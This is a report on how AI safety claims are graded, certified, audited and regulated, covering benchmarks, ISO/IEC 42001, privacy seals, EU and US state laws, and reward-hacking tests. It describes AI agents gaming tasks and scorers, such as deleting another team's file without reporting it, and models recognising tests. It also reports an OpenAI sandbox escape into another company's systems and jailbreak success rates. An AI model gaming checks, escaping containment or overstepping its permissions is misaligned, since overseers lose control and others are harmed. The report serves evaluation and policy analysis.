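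Grok 4.1 Fast earned one of xAI's Bs. In Cisco's tests, attackers succeeded in 88% of long conversations with it when its reasoning mode was off, the worst result of the 15 models. Turning the mode on roughly halved their success rate. Someone who saw only the B would not know about either result. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) similarly reports that the safety of leading models depends on the language, whether they are handling text or images, and how they are tested.

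The Cloud Security Alliance gives models an overall grade from A to F that combines safety with five other "pillars": transparency, reliability, security, privacy and reputation. It also publishes a grade for each pillar. These are more informative than the overall grade, because consistent answers can raise a model's overall grade without helping a buyer who is worried about leaks of patient data.

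### Training on the test

Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, which covers a well-known set of 400 harmful requests, marks the test as saturated after results from 81 models, meaning that it no longer separates them well. The lab's *XSTest* page does the same for an older test that also pairs harmless requests with similar-looking dangerous ones. The HarmBench results come from a version that asks for each harmful thing directly, whereas the original disguised the requests with 16 methods of attack. A developer could truthfully advertise an excellent "HarmBench" score for a model that was never tested against those attacks.

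Models may do well on these tests because they have become better at recognising harmful requests, or because they have learned the questions. Both sets of questions are public, so they can end up in a model's training data, by accident or because a developer puts them there. This is called contamination. It is easy to define for a mathematics test, where having seen the answers makes a model's score invalid, but harder to define for refusals, because showing a model dangerous requests and teaching it to decline them is ordinary safety training.

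Testers can check how much of a model's score comes from memory by giving it new questions of the same kind. Suppose a model refuses 96% of the public questions. If it also refuses about 95% of the new ones, the training worked. If it refuses only 75%, much of its score came from memory. Testers have to keep the new questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

Scale AI's work for NVIDIA shows why it also matters who writes the test. Scale AI gave NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning extra safety training, then tested it on FORTRESS, which gives separate scores for risk and for refusing harmless requests. Lower is better for both. With the model's reasoning switched on, the risk score fell from 25.8 to 15.3, but the score for needless refusals rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. The first stage of training had already brought the risk score down to 20.8 without adding refusals, so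 the later stages cut it by about 5.5 points while raising needless refusals by 4.5 points. An average that weights the two scores equally would count that as progress, but users with harmless requests, such as the poisons unit, might not.

Scale AI's staff wrote the dangerous prompts used in training, and the company also made the FORTRESS test, so the prompts and the test may share a style that real attackers don't. Nothing suggests that Scale AI trained the model on FORTRESS questions, but an improvement on another organization's test would be stronger evidence. Turning reasoning on or off affected the risk score more than the training did. With reasoning off, the trained model scored 38.1, worse than the untrained model with reasoning on.

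Scale AI did check whether another improvement carried over to new situations. It trained a larger NVIDIA model to decline requests to sort people by guessed traits such as religion, and the share it declined rose from 8% to 59%. In two areas left out of the training, tenant screening and enforcement, the model declined 54%. This suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of questions, although Scale AI wrote this test too. The training used only about $186 of computing time, so a better score is weak evidence of how careful a developer is, even when the model has improved.

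Private questions also have drawbacks. To test a closed model, testers have to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could in principle record them and train on them later. Testers can avoid this problem with open models by running them locally. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to spot bad questions. Testers can replace the questions regularly, but then a model's score may change because the new set is harder or easier. Even new, secret questions are of limited use if the model can recognise that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

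## Certificates for AI companies and products

An auditor can read a company's internal records and question its staff, while benchmark testers and rating panels mostly work from outside. If the company meets certain written criteria, a certifying body issues a certificate. For AI companies, the main criteria are in ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

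### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

The standard applies to a company's management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records it uses to run part of its work. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) summarises the requirement as establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving such a system for AI. According to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page by 365agents, which sells AI voice agents, the standard has 38 controls. They cover, for example, who is accountable, how the company assesses the impact of its AI systems, where its data comes from and how it deals with suppliers.

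An auditor therefore checks whether the company has procedures for these matters and whether its records show that staff follow them. Suppose a company notes in its risk register that its AI agent sometimes deletes users' files. It puts a manager in charge of the risk, decides the risk is acceptable and reviews that decision every quarter. The auditor could find this process in good order even though the agent still deletes files.

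The audit is still useful because it can check whether anyone at the company is responsible for incidents. A company where nobody is responsible will probably handle them worse, and outsiders would struggle to discover this from published documents. But a certificate for the company's process is at best indirect evidence about its product.

### Who certifies, who pays and what the certificate covers

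Independent certification bodies issue the certificates, not ISO, which does not let anyone use its logo in connection with them. A national accreditation body usually checks that a certifier is competent, but accreditation is optional. ISO recommends that certifiers follow its general rules but does not require them to have anyone verify that they do. A buyer who sees only the words "ISO 42001 certified" therefore cannot tell whether anyone has checked the certifier. Anthropic's certificate came from Schellman, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited.

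Auditing AI also requires specialised knowledge, so ISO (2025) published additional rules for these certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. The standard's table of contents lists auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest, how long an audit should take, later surveillance audits and the withdrawal of certificates. Anthropic obtained its certificate six months before these rules came out.

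The company that wants the certificate pays the certifier and can choose a different one next time. Accreditation and rules on conflicts of interest limit the damage this can do, but a certifier known for often refusing certification would still have trouble finding new clients.

A certificate covers only what its scope statement lists. Microsoft has one certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and another, from the certifier Mastermind, for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. "Microsoft is certified" would be a poor summary because these certificates don't cover the company's many other products.

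Anthropic holds the certificate, and so does OpenAI, according to StackPosture, a third-party tracker that checked in June 2026. If both have it, a buyer can't use it to choose between Claude and ChatGPT.

### How holders announce it

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate under a headline about "ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI". It fairly described the certificate as "independent validation that we have implemented a comprehensive framework" for identifying and reducing risks, and hoped it would reassure the public of "our strong commitment to AI safety". The auditors had examined the company's arrangements for verifying how its systems behave, not the behaviour itself, and Anthropic did not claim that they had found Claude safe. But a hurried reader could easily conclude that the auditors had verified the behaviour, because Anthropic listed "rigorous testing and monitoring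 to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's key elements.

The business software company Salesforce wrote that it had "achieved ISO 42001 accreditation" for its Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI products. Accreditation is for the bodies that issue certificates, so even a certificate holder can confuse accreditation with certification. Salesforce also presented the certificate as a reason for customers to trust its AI.

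Certifiers have long known that buyers confuse a well-run company with a good product. *Management System Standard Certification*, guidance from the British certifier BSI, lets clients put BSI's mark on websites, vehicles and business cards but not on products. An earlier version of the general rules, which Sidney Vianna quotes in the forum thread *CB Registration Marks*, also prohibited any use of the mark that people might interpret as "denoting product conformity". A ban on marking products is easy to apply to a kettle, which comes in a box, but harder to apply to a chatbot, because its website serves as both the company's stationery and the product's packaging.

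Certifying a product requires a different kind of scheme, such as AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. It includes technical tests, so it depends partly on what an agent does. That makes it more relevant than ISO/IEC 42001 to a hospital that wants an agent to manage appointments. The hospital would still need to know whether the testers gave the agent the same tools and permissions it will have at work, and whether they retested it after its model last changed.

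### The warning from web privacy seals

In the early 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organization that certified their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) investigated whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it. For about half a million of the most visited websites, Edelman compared the membership lists of TRUSTe and a competitor, BBBOnLine, with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

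| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy among certified | Untrustworthy among uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine Privacy | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Most certified sites were trustworthy, but a visitor who saw the seal should have become slightly more suspicious. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a certificate is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy applicants get it at a higher rate than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites in his data and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones.

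The TRUSTe sites still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. He ran this comparison because certified sites might simply have been more complicated, which would have given them more ways to fail. The difference also remained after he allowed for how popular a site was and whether it was commercial.

His explanation is adverse selection, the process that drives good cars off Akerlof's used-car market. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, so a bad site could get the seal about as easily as a good one, and a site that people had reason to distrust stood to gain more from it. TRUSTe also earned up to $7,999 a year for each site it certified and nothing for those it rejected. It reported withdrawing only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member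 to change anything.

The seal appears to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. (The 5.4% above covers only members among the most visited sites.) Edelman had no measurements from earlier years, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. If he is right, respectable early members such as Microsoft gave the seal a good reputation, which later members could exploit until the public noticed.

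TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something before it was certified. This shows that the process had some effect, but not that it kept out the right sites. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe had never promised to control. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site could send, so Maxmoolah.com, which offered "free" gifts, could hold the seal even though a test address given to it received 485 messages a week. Edelman, who discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users care about these things and take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. In its terms, TRUSTe told users not to rely on its certifications.

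TRUSTe could miss serious violations even on privacy, its supposed speciality. It investigated Gratis Internet in 2004 and found nothing wrong. New York's attorney general later sued the company for selling the personal details of 7.2 million users, which its privacy policy had promised not to do.

### When a certificate escapes the problem

BBBOnLine also charged its members, up to $7,000 a year, so charging applicants cannot fully explain TRUSTe's result. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and evaluators near the applicant could check. A site that cheated its customers would have found these requirements much harder to meet than filling in a form.

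But the evidence that this stricter approach worked is weak. Three of BBBOnLine's 287 members were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for uncertified sites, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among the more complicated sites, members were estimated to be more likely than uncertified sites to be untrustworthy, though that difference wasn't significant either. Edelman's study is therefore much better evidence that a lax seal can fail than that a strict one succeeds. Strictness also limited how many sites BBBOnLine could certify. It had issued only 631 certificates, built up a backlog and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

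A certificate is most likely to avoid TRUSTe's problem if its criteria are harder for applicants with bad products to meet, the certifier itself checks how applicants behave, and the certifier has something to lose from a wrong decision. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and publishing the complaints they receive so that outsiders can see whether anyone investigates them.

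ISO/IEC 42001 has better checks than TRUSTe. An outside auditor examines the company, an accreditation body can examine the auditor, and certifiers have procedures for re-examining the company later and withdrawing its certificate. The standard is weaker on criteria, because a careless developer might have to hire consultants and write many documents to be certified, but its product could stay as dangerous as before. This does not show that certified AI companies are worse than others, which would take a comparison like Edelman's.

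### A proposal to certify outcomes

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate based on what happens when people use a system. It uses "responsible AI" for a company's internal process and "trustworthy AI" for real-world results that outsiders can verify. It points out that car buyers rely on tests of the finished car and how it performs on the road, as well as on how carefully the factory built it.

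A comparison of ten existing schemes rates each as strong, partial or none on several dimensions. ISO/IEC 42001 is rated strong on assurance and on covering a system's whole life. It is rated "none" on real-world impact, where no scheme does better than "partial", and "none" on giving the market a usable signal. The last rating is debatable, because Anthropic, Microsoft and Salesforce all advertise their certificates and evidently expect buyers to care, although buyers can learn little about the product from them.

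The proposed certificate would go beyond present schemes in five ways:

- Its results would be standardized, so that buyers could rank systems.
- Assessors would examine deployed systems, including their users and the policies around them, and would keep doing so after release.
- They would look for evidence of benefit as well as of risk, such as better access to a service.
- The certifying institution would have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, and someone would regularly check that different certifiers reach consistent results.
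- The outcome would be a simple indicator that buyers, investors and regulators could use.

Certificates would come in tiers. The lowest would use evidence that many developers already have, such as test results and incident records, and higher tiers would require stronger evidence of good outcomes. The tiers are modeled on LEED, a four-level rating system for green buildings. A building can earn a LEED rating without doing perfectly on every criterion. Papakonstantinou and colleagues expect the certificates to be adopted in the same way as SOC 2, a voluntary security audit that became nearly compulsory in practice because large customers began to insist on it.

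Assessing deployed systems would fix the main weakness of ISO/IEC 42001, but it would make the first requirement harder to meet, because only systems doing the same job in similar places could be sensibly ranked against each other. The proposal's emphasis on benefit should not let a good score for helping thousands of patients make up for a medical chatbot giving a few of them fatal advice. The proposal includes a minimum standard for risk, which a system would have to meet before getting any credit for its benefits.

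Feasibility is the most doubtful part. Papakonstantinou and colleagues say that critics exaggerate the difficulty, because developers already produce much of the evidence and it only needs standardizing and verifying. But earlier in the paper they argue that models can detect and game tests, that monitoring after release is largely absent, and that nobody has mature measures of benefit. The lowest tier would have to rely on much the same evidence they criticize, although independent checks would make it harder for a company to misreport its results. The certifying institution would also need funding from somewhere other than the companies it judges.

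### How people respond to labels

Even an accurate label would still need to influence what people do. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested whether a very strong form of assurance, formal verification, does so. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing can check only some inputs. Such a proof could show, for instance, that an automated financial adviser never recommends a risky portfolio to a client who has asked to avoid risk.

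The researchers asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. One group got an automated adviser with no information about its quality. A second group read that TÜV, a well-known German inspection organization, had certified the automated adviser's processes. A third read that the automated adviser had been mathematically proven to work correctly. A fourth group got a human adviser.

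| Automated adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

Neither label had a statistically significant effect on trust or on the sum invested. Tausch and colleagues point to the higher median for the verified adviser and speculate that labels may influence behaviour unconsciously. Their data give little support for this, since differences of that size could easily arise by chance. Given the spread of the answers, the proof could have had any effect from lowering the average investment by about €3,000 to raising it by about €12,000. The money was also imaginary, so participants had little reason to study the labels.

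People who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better than people who had no information, but the adviser's results affected trust more than the proof did. Participants trusted the adviser far more when told that it had gained 10% a year than when told that it had lost 3% a year, although the description attributed both results partly to the market.

Warning labels might work better than reassuring ones because they tell people what to look out for. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings with 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, and registered their predictions in advance. Each participant discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw a banner stating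 that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong", and the fourth group's also said that this harms relationships and well-being.

Simply stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. These effects were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings did not reliably make people less convinced that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

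The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The strongest warning reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was. The researchers had decided beforehand that effects below 0.15 would be too small to matter. They could rule out that the strongest warning increased willingness to make amends by 0.15 or more, but it could have reduced belief in being right by as much as 0.20. Even a reduction that large would leave most of the flattery's influence in place.

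The warning was accurate, and people seem to have believed it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling that none of the banners reduced. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters its users but think they are immune themselves.

A true label may therefore fail to protect the person who reads it. It is more likely to help when someone with expertise and the power to reject the product acts on it first. Tausch and colleagues think that professional buyers might make better use of a formal proof than bank customers do. A hospital's purchasing department could reject an agent that had failed its tests, which would protect patients who never saw the results. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing the flattering chatbot itself, for example by having it ask about a quarrel before it takes the user's side.

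## Legal marks and mandatory audits

Some marks and audits are becoming compulsory. From December 2027, anyone who sells software in the European Union for ranking job applicants will have to put the CE mark on it. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Companies can be fined for breaking these rules, but they still do much of the work of judging whether they comply.

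### The CE mark

The CE mark, found on products such as toys and kettles, is a manufacturer's declaration that its product meets the EU's legal requirements. The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends the mark to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as selecting staff, marking exams or deciding who gets credit, or because it is a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates, such as a lift or medical device. The maker must manage the system's risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and security. The mark applies to a system with a stated purpose, so it is more specific than a grade for a company or a score for a model.

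In most cases the maker decides whether its own system passes. The maker of the recruitment software checks it against the requirements, documents the evidence and signs a declaration, and no outsider has to examine the software before it goes on sale. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can do the same only if they have fully applied official standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, which is an assessor approved by a national government. AI in a lift or a medical device goes through the procedure that already applies to the product, which often involves a notified body too. If a notified body was involved, buyers will find its number next to the mark.

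Even a self-assessed CE mark is stronger than a pledge. The maker has to keep its documentation for ten years, and authorities can demand to see it, fine the maker or order the system off the market.

Makers can also rely on a "presumption of conformity". If a system follows a harmonised standard (a European standard that the EU has listed in its official journal), authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. For example, if such a standard describes how recruitment software should keep logs, a maker that follows it doesn't have to prove separately that its logs are good enough. The presumption doesn't extend to the software's accuracy, and an authority can still show that the logs are inadequate. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 brings no presumption unless the EU has listed that standard.

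The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A CE mark on an AI medical device sold today therefore refers to medical device rules, not the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### What signing the EU's code proves

The CE mark does not apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Their developers have separate duties under the AI Act, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Developers can choose whether to sign it, but they must obey the law either way.

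A developer that signs the code gets a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, and the European Commission takes its commitments into account when setting a fine. Developers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way. A signature shows that a company has promised to follow the code, but not that it has kept its promise or that its models are safe. It is still better than a signature on the White House commitments of 2023, because a regulator can check what the company does next.

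Refusing to sign also proves little. Meta declined, arguing that the code went further than the law, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral signed, but the Future of Life Institute gave it an F for Safety Frameworks. The institute grades what companies publish, but the code lets a developer give its framework to the Commission without publishing it in full, so Mistral could deserve the F and still be complying with the code.

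### What American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for "frontier" developers, meaning those that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California has also passed two laws about auditors.

| Law | What someone checks | Who checks | Whose criteria | Legal benefit |
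|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Whether a developer follows its own framework and the disclosure rules | State officials, if they investigate | Mostly the developer's | The developer avoids fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | An auditor hired by the developer, as well as officials | Mostly the developer's | The developer avoids fines |
| California's SB 813 | An auditor's expertise and independence | A state agency | The agency's | A developer can cite its audit in court |
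| California's AB 1405 | An auditor's registration and conduct | The same agency | The law's and the profession's | The auditor may sell audits |

Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and protection of model weights, but the company chooses the thresholds. It can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did. Until it does, breaking the pledge is illegal, which was not true of Anthropic's original policy in 2023.

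New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closely follows California's law but lets a state office add disclosure rules. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The first-violation maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. Earlier drafts required an outside audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final version does not.

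New York will publish a list of large developers that have filed a disclosure statement. The statement gives a company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so being listed does not mean that anyone has checked the company's safety. RAISE stands for "Responsible AI Safety and Education", so a company that advertised itself as "RAISE-compliant" could easily mislead people.

### An incident that did not have to be reported

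SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident". In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had no duty to tell the state, because of how the law defines such an incident. The definition has four parts:

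| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the July break-out qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals model weights without permission, causing death or injury | No, nobody was reported hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, the harm was too small |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, control was lost but nobody was reported hurt |
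| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Debatable |

The second part comes closer than it may seem, because "catastrophic risk" includes cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision and models that evade their developer's control, which is roughly what happened. But the law counts only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

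The fourth part doesn't require any injury. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so the exclusion might not apply. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report the break-out only if exploiting a flaw in its software counted as "deceptive techniques" and the break-out showed materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether both conditions were met, and it could plausibly decide they weren't.

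California legislators deliberately narrowed the definition of an incident in SB 53. A State Assembly analysis lists an amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". New York and Illinois use the same four-part definition, so their shorter 72-hour deadline would not have made a difference.

A developer can therefore comply with all three laws even after its models have broken into another company. From 2027 California will publish anonymised information each year about the incidents it has reviewed, but it could report none for the year of the break-out. KQED notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed such escapes, and that other developers may have had them too.

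Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong but doesn't think the work is finished. The definition should arguably stay fairly narrow, because models misbehave in tests so often that officials could not usefully read a report on every incident. But a rule covering any model that enters an outsider's computers without permission would produce far fewer reports, and would have covered this case.

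### Challenging false claims

All three state laws also prohibit developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, and prohibit large developers from making such statements about compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer would not break the law merely because a reassuring statement turned out to be wrong. A claim that a chatbot is safe for children would usually fall outside these rules because it is not about catastrophic risk.

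Ordinary consumer law covers such claims. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. A factual claim can be deceptive simply because the company lacked adequate evidence for it.

Two FTC cases from 2025 show how this works, although neither involved a claim that an AI was harmless. The company accessiBe claimed that its AI tool could make any website comply with a published standard for access by disabled people. The FTC alleged that the tool failed to do this and that the company presented paid reviews as independent opinions. The company agreed to pay $1 million. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said the detector was 53% accurate on general text in independent testing. Workado agreed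 not to make such claims without reliable evidence. Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC was right.

The FTC could compare one claim with a written standard and the other with a test result. "Our AI is safe" can't be checked this way, so a company worried about legal trouble has a reason to prefer that wording. Buyers should give more weight to specific claims, because a false one puts the company at greater risk.

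### The audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states that makes large developers undergo an independent audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. These rules include the ban on misleading statements, so the auditor has to consider whether the developer's public claims about catastrophic risk are true. The audit does not have to cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a separate section of the law.

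The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers don't have this access. The developer may make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The maximum fines are the same as New York's, and a developer can be fined for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework.

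Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) object in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law calls for a profession that does not yet exist. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law. Their support may reflect a wish for scrutiny, but it also suggests that neither company expects the audits to be very burdensome.

### California's approved auditors

California is trying to create that profession, although it does not require developers to use it. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. The state will designate only the auditors, and the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes clear that the law does not endorse any AI system or model.

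Earlier drafts gave developers much more protection from lawsuits. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a plan for private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Removing the presumption probably made the label more reliable. Developers that expect to be sued have the most to gain from legal protection, so the certificate might have attracted the wrong applicants, as TRUSTe's privacy seal did.

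Legislators also dropped a plan, described by the California State Assembly, for a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. Auditors will instead propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply for designation, so two designated auditors could judge the same model by different tests.

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work or seek a job with a client during an audit. An earlier draft also barred them from working for the client for a year afterwards, but the final law does not. The auditor gives its report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Auditors must show their registration number in all advertising, but the statement that registration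 is not an endorsement goes on the agency's website, where fewer customers will see it.

### Whether the audits will be reliable

In both states, the developer can choose and pay its auditor. Neither Illinois nor California's SB 813 allows the payment to depend on the result, and Illinois also forbids the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. But these auditors, like the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, depend on clients who can replace them.

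An experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, suggests that auditors report more accurately when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Factories there normally did both, and their auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), some auditors were instead assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by repeat measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its law, so it could fund auditors the same way and assign them itself. However, the experiment changed several things at once, and an AI company's internal controls are much harder to recheck than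 emissions.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 mainly because it considers AI auditing immature. It argued that the bill set few objective qualifications for auditors, but that state designation would still make them look credible. It preferred risk management programmes and impact assessments. Companies can carry these out themselves, so outsiders would have to trust the companies' own accounts. But the objection to audits is sound where an auditor has to decide whether a model is safe, since experts disagree about how to establish that.

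This argument is less persuasive against Illinois, where the auditor mostly checks whether a company did what it promised. An auditor can find out whether a promised test took place without settling how dangerous the model is. But a company can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. Suppose one developer promises 100 hours of attacks by outside experts on each new model and manages only 80, while another promises "appropriate testing" and does 10 hours. The first has broken its framework and risks a fine, while the second may well pass. Anyone who relies on a clean audit therefore also needs to read the framework.

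## Testing one property at a time: the Frontier Hazard Tracker and government tests

An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, but a buyer also needs to know the results. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such results, on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Each benchmark measures something narrow, such as whether a model helps people make chemical weapons, flatters its users or cheats on tasks. Gray Swan lists each result separately instead of averaging them into one score, as Artificial Analysis does with its own results.

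Suppose the hospital manager wants an agent to handle appointments. The agent might delete requests to clear a backlog (a form of reward hacking) or obey an instruction hidden in an email to the hospital (prompt injection). It could be good at avoiding one of these failures but not the other, so she would learn more from a separate test result for each than from the word "safe".

### How testers measure cheating

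Reward hacking starts in training. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and NIST explains that they have to design these tasks carefully, or models will learn unintended ways to earn the reward. A model may continue to use these methods when customers use it.

Testers can look for cheating by reading records of what an agent did. They can also plant a shortcut in a task and have a program detect whether the agent takes it. Planted shortcuts give more consistent results because nobody has to judge each case, but testers who rely on them will miss any cheating they didn't think of.

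*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan gives each model 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times, for at least 125 runs per model. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

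"Reward hacking" is a rather narrow name for what this definition covers, since an agent can cross a boundary without fooling any scorer. The broad definition suits buyers, because the team that lost its file would hardly care whether the agent was seeking a high score. But it makes Gray Swan's figures hard to compare with those from narrower tests.

A model's result is its average rate of cheating across the 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both got 4.1%. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would get 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of its runs in every scenario. A company could keep the first model away from the tasks it cheats on, but would have to check all of the second model's work.

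How often a model cheats also depends on how hard the task is. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks with several steps, some chained together to imitate longer jobs. The agents could skip checks, infer answers from nearby information or tamper with the functions that evaluated them. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, a model with a very low rate in Gray Swan's scenarios might still cheat when a customer gives it a task it cannot do honestly.

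MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the testing organization METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. The later Opus 5.5 may well be more honest, but its 4.1% came from different tasks, so the two figures don't show how much Anthropic improved.

Thaman also tried making the test environments harder to exploit. Simple changes reduced cheating by the same models by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without making them worse at the tasks. This implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. A hospital could therefore prevent a good deal of cheating through the permissions and checks it puts around an agent. A rate of reward hacking also describes a model in a particular environment, and could change if the hospital's environment is easier to exploit than Gray Swan's.

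### How testers measure resistance to hidden instructions

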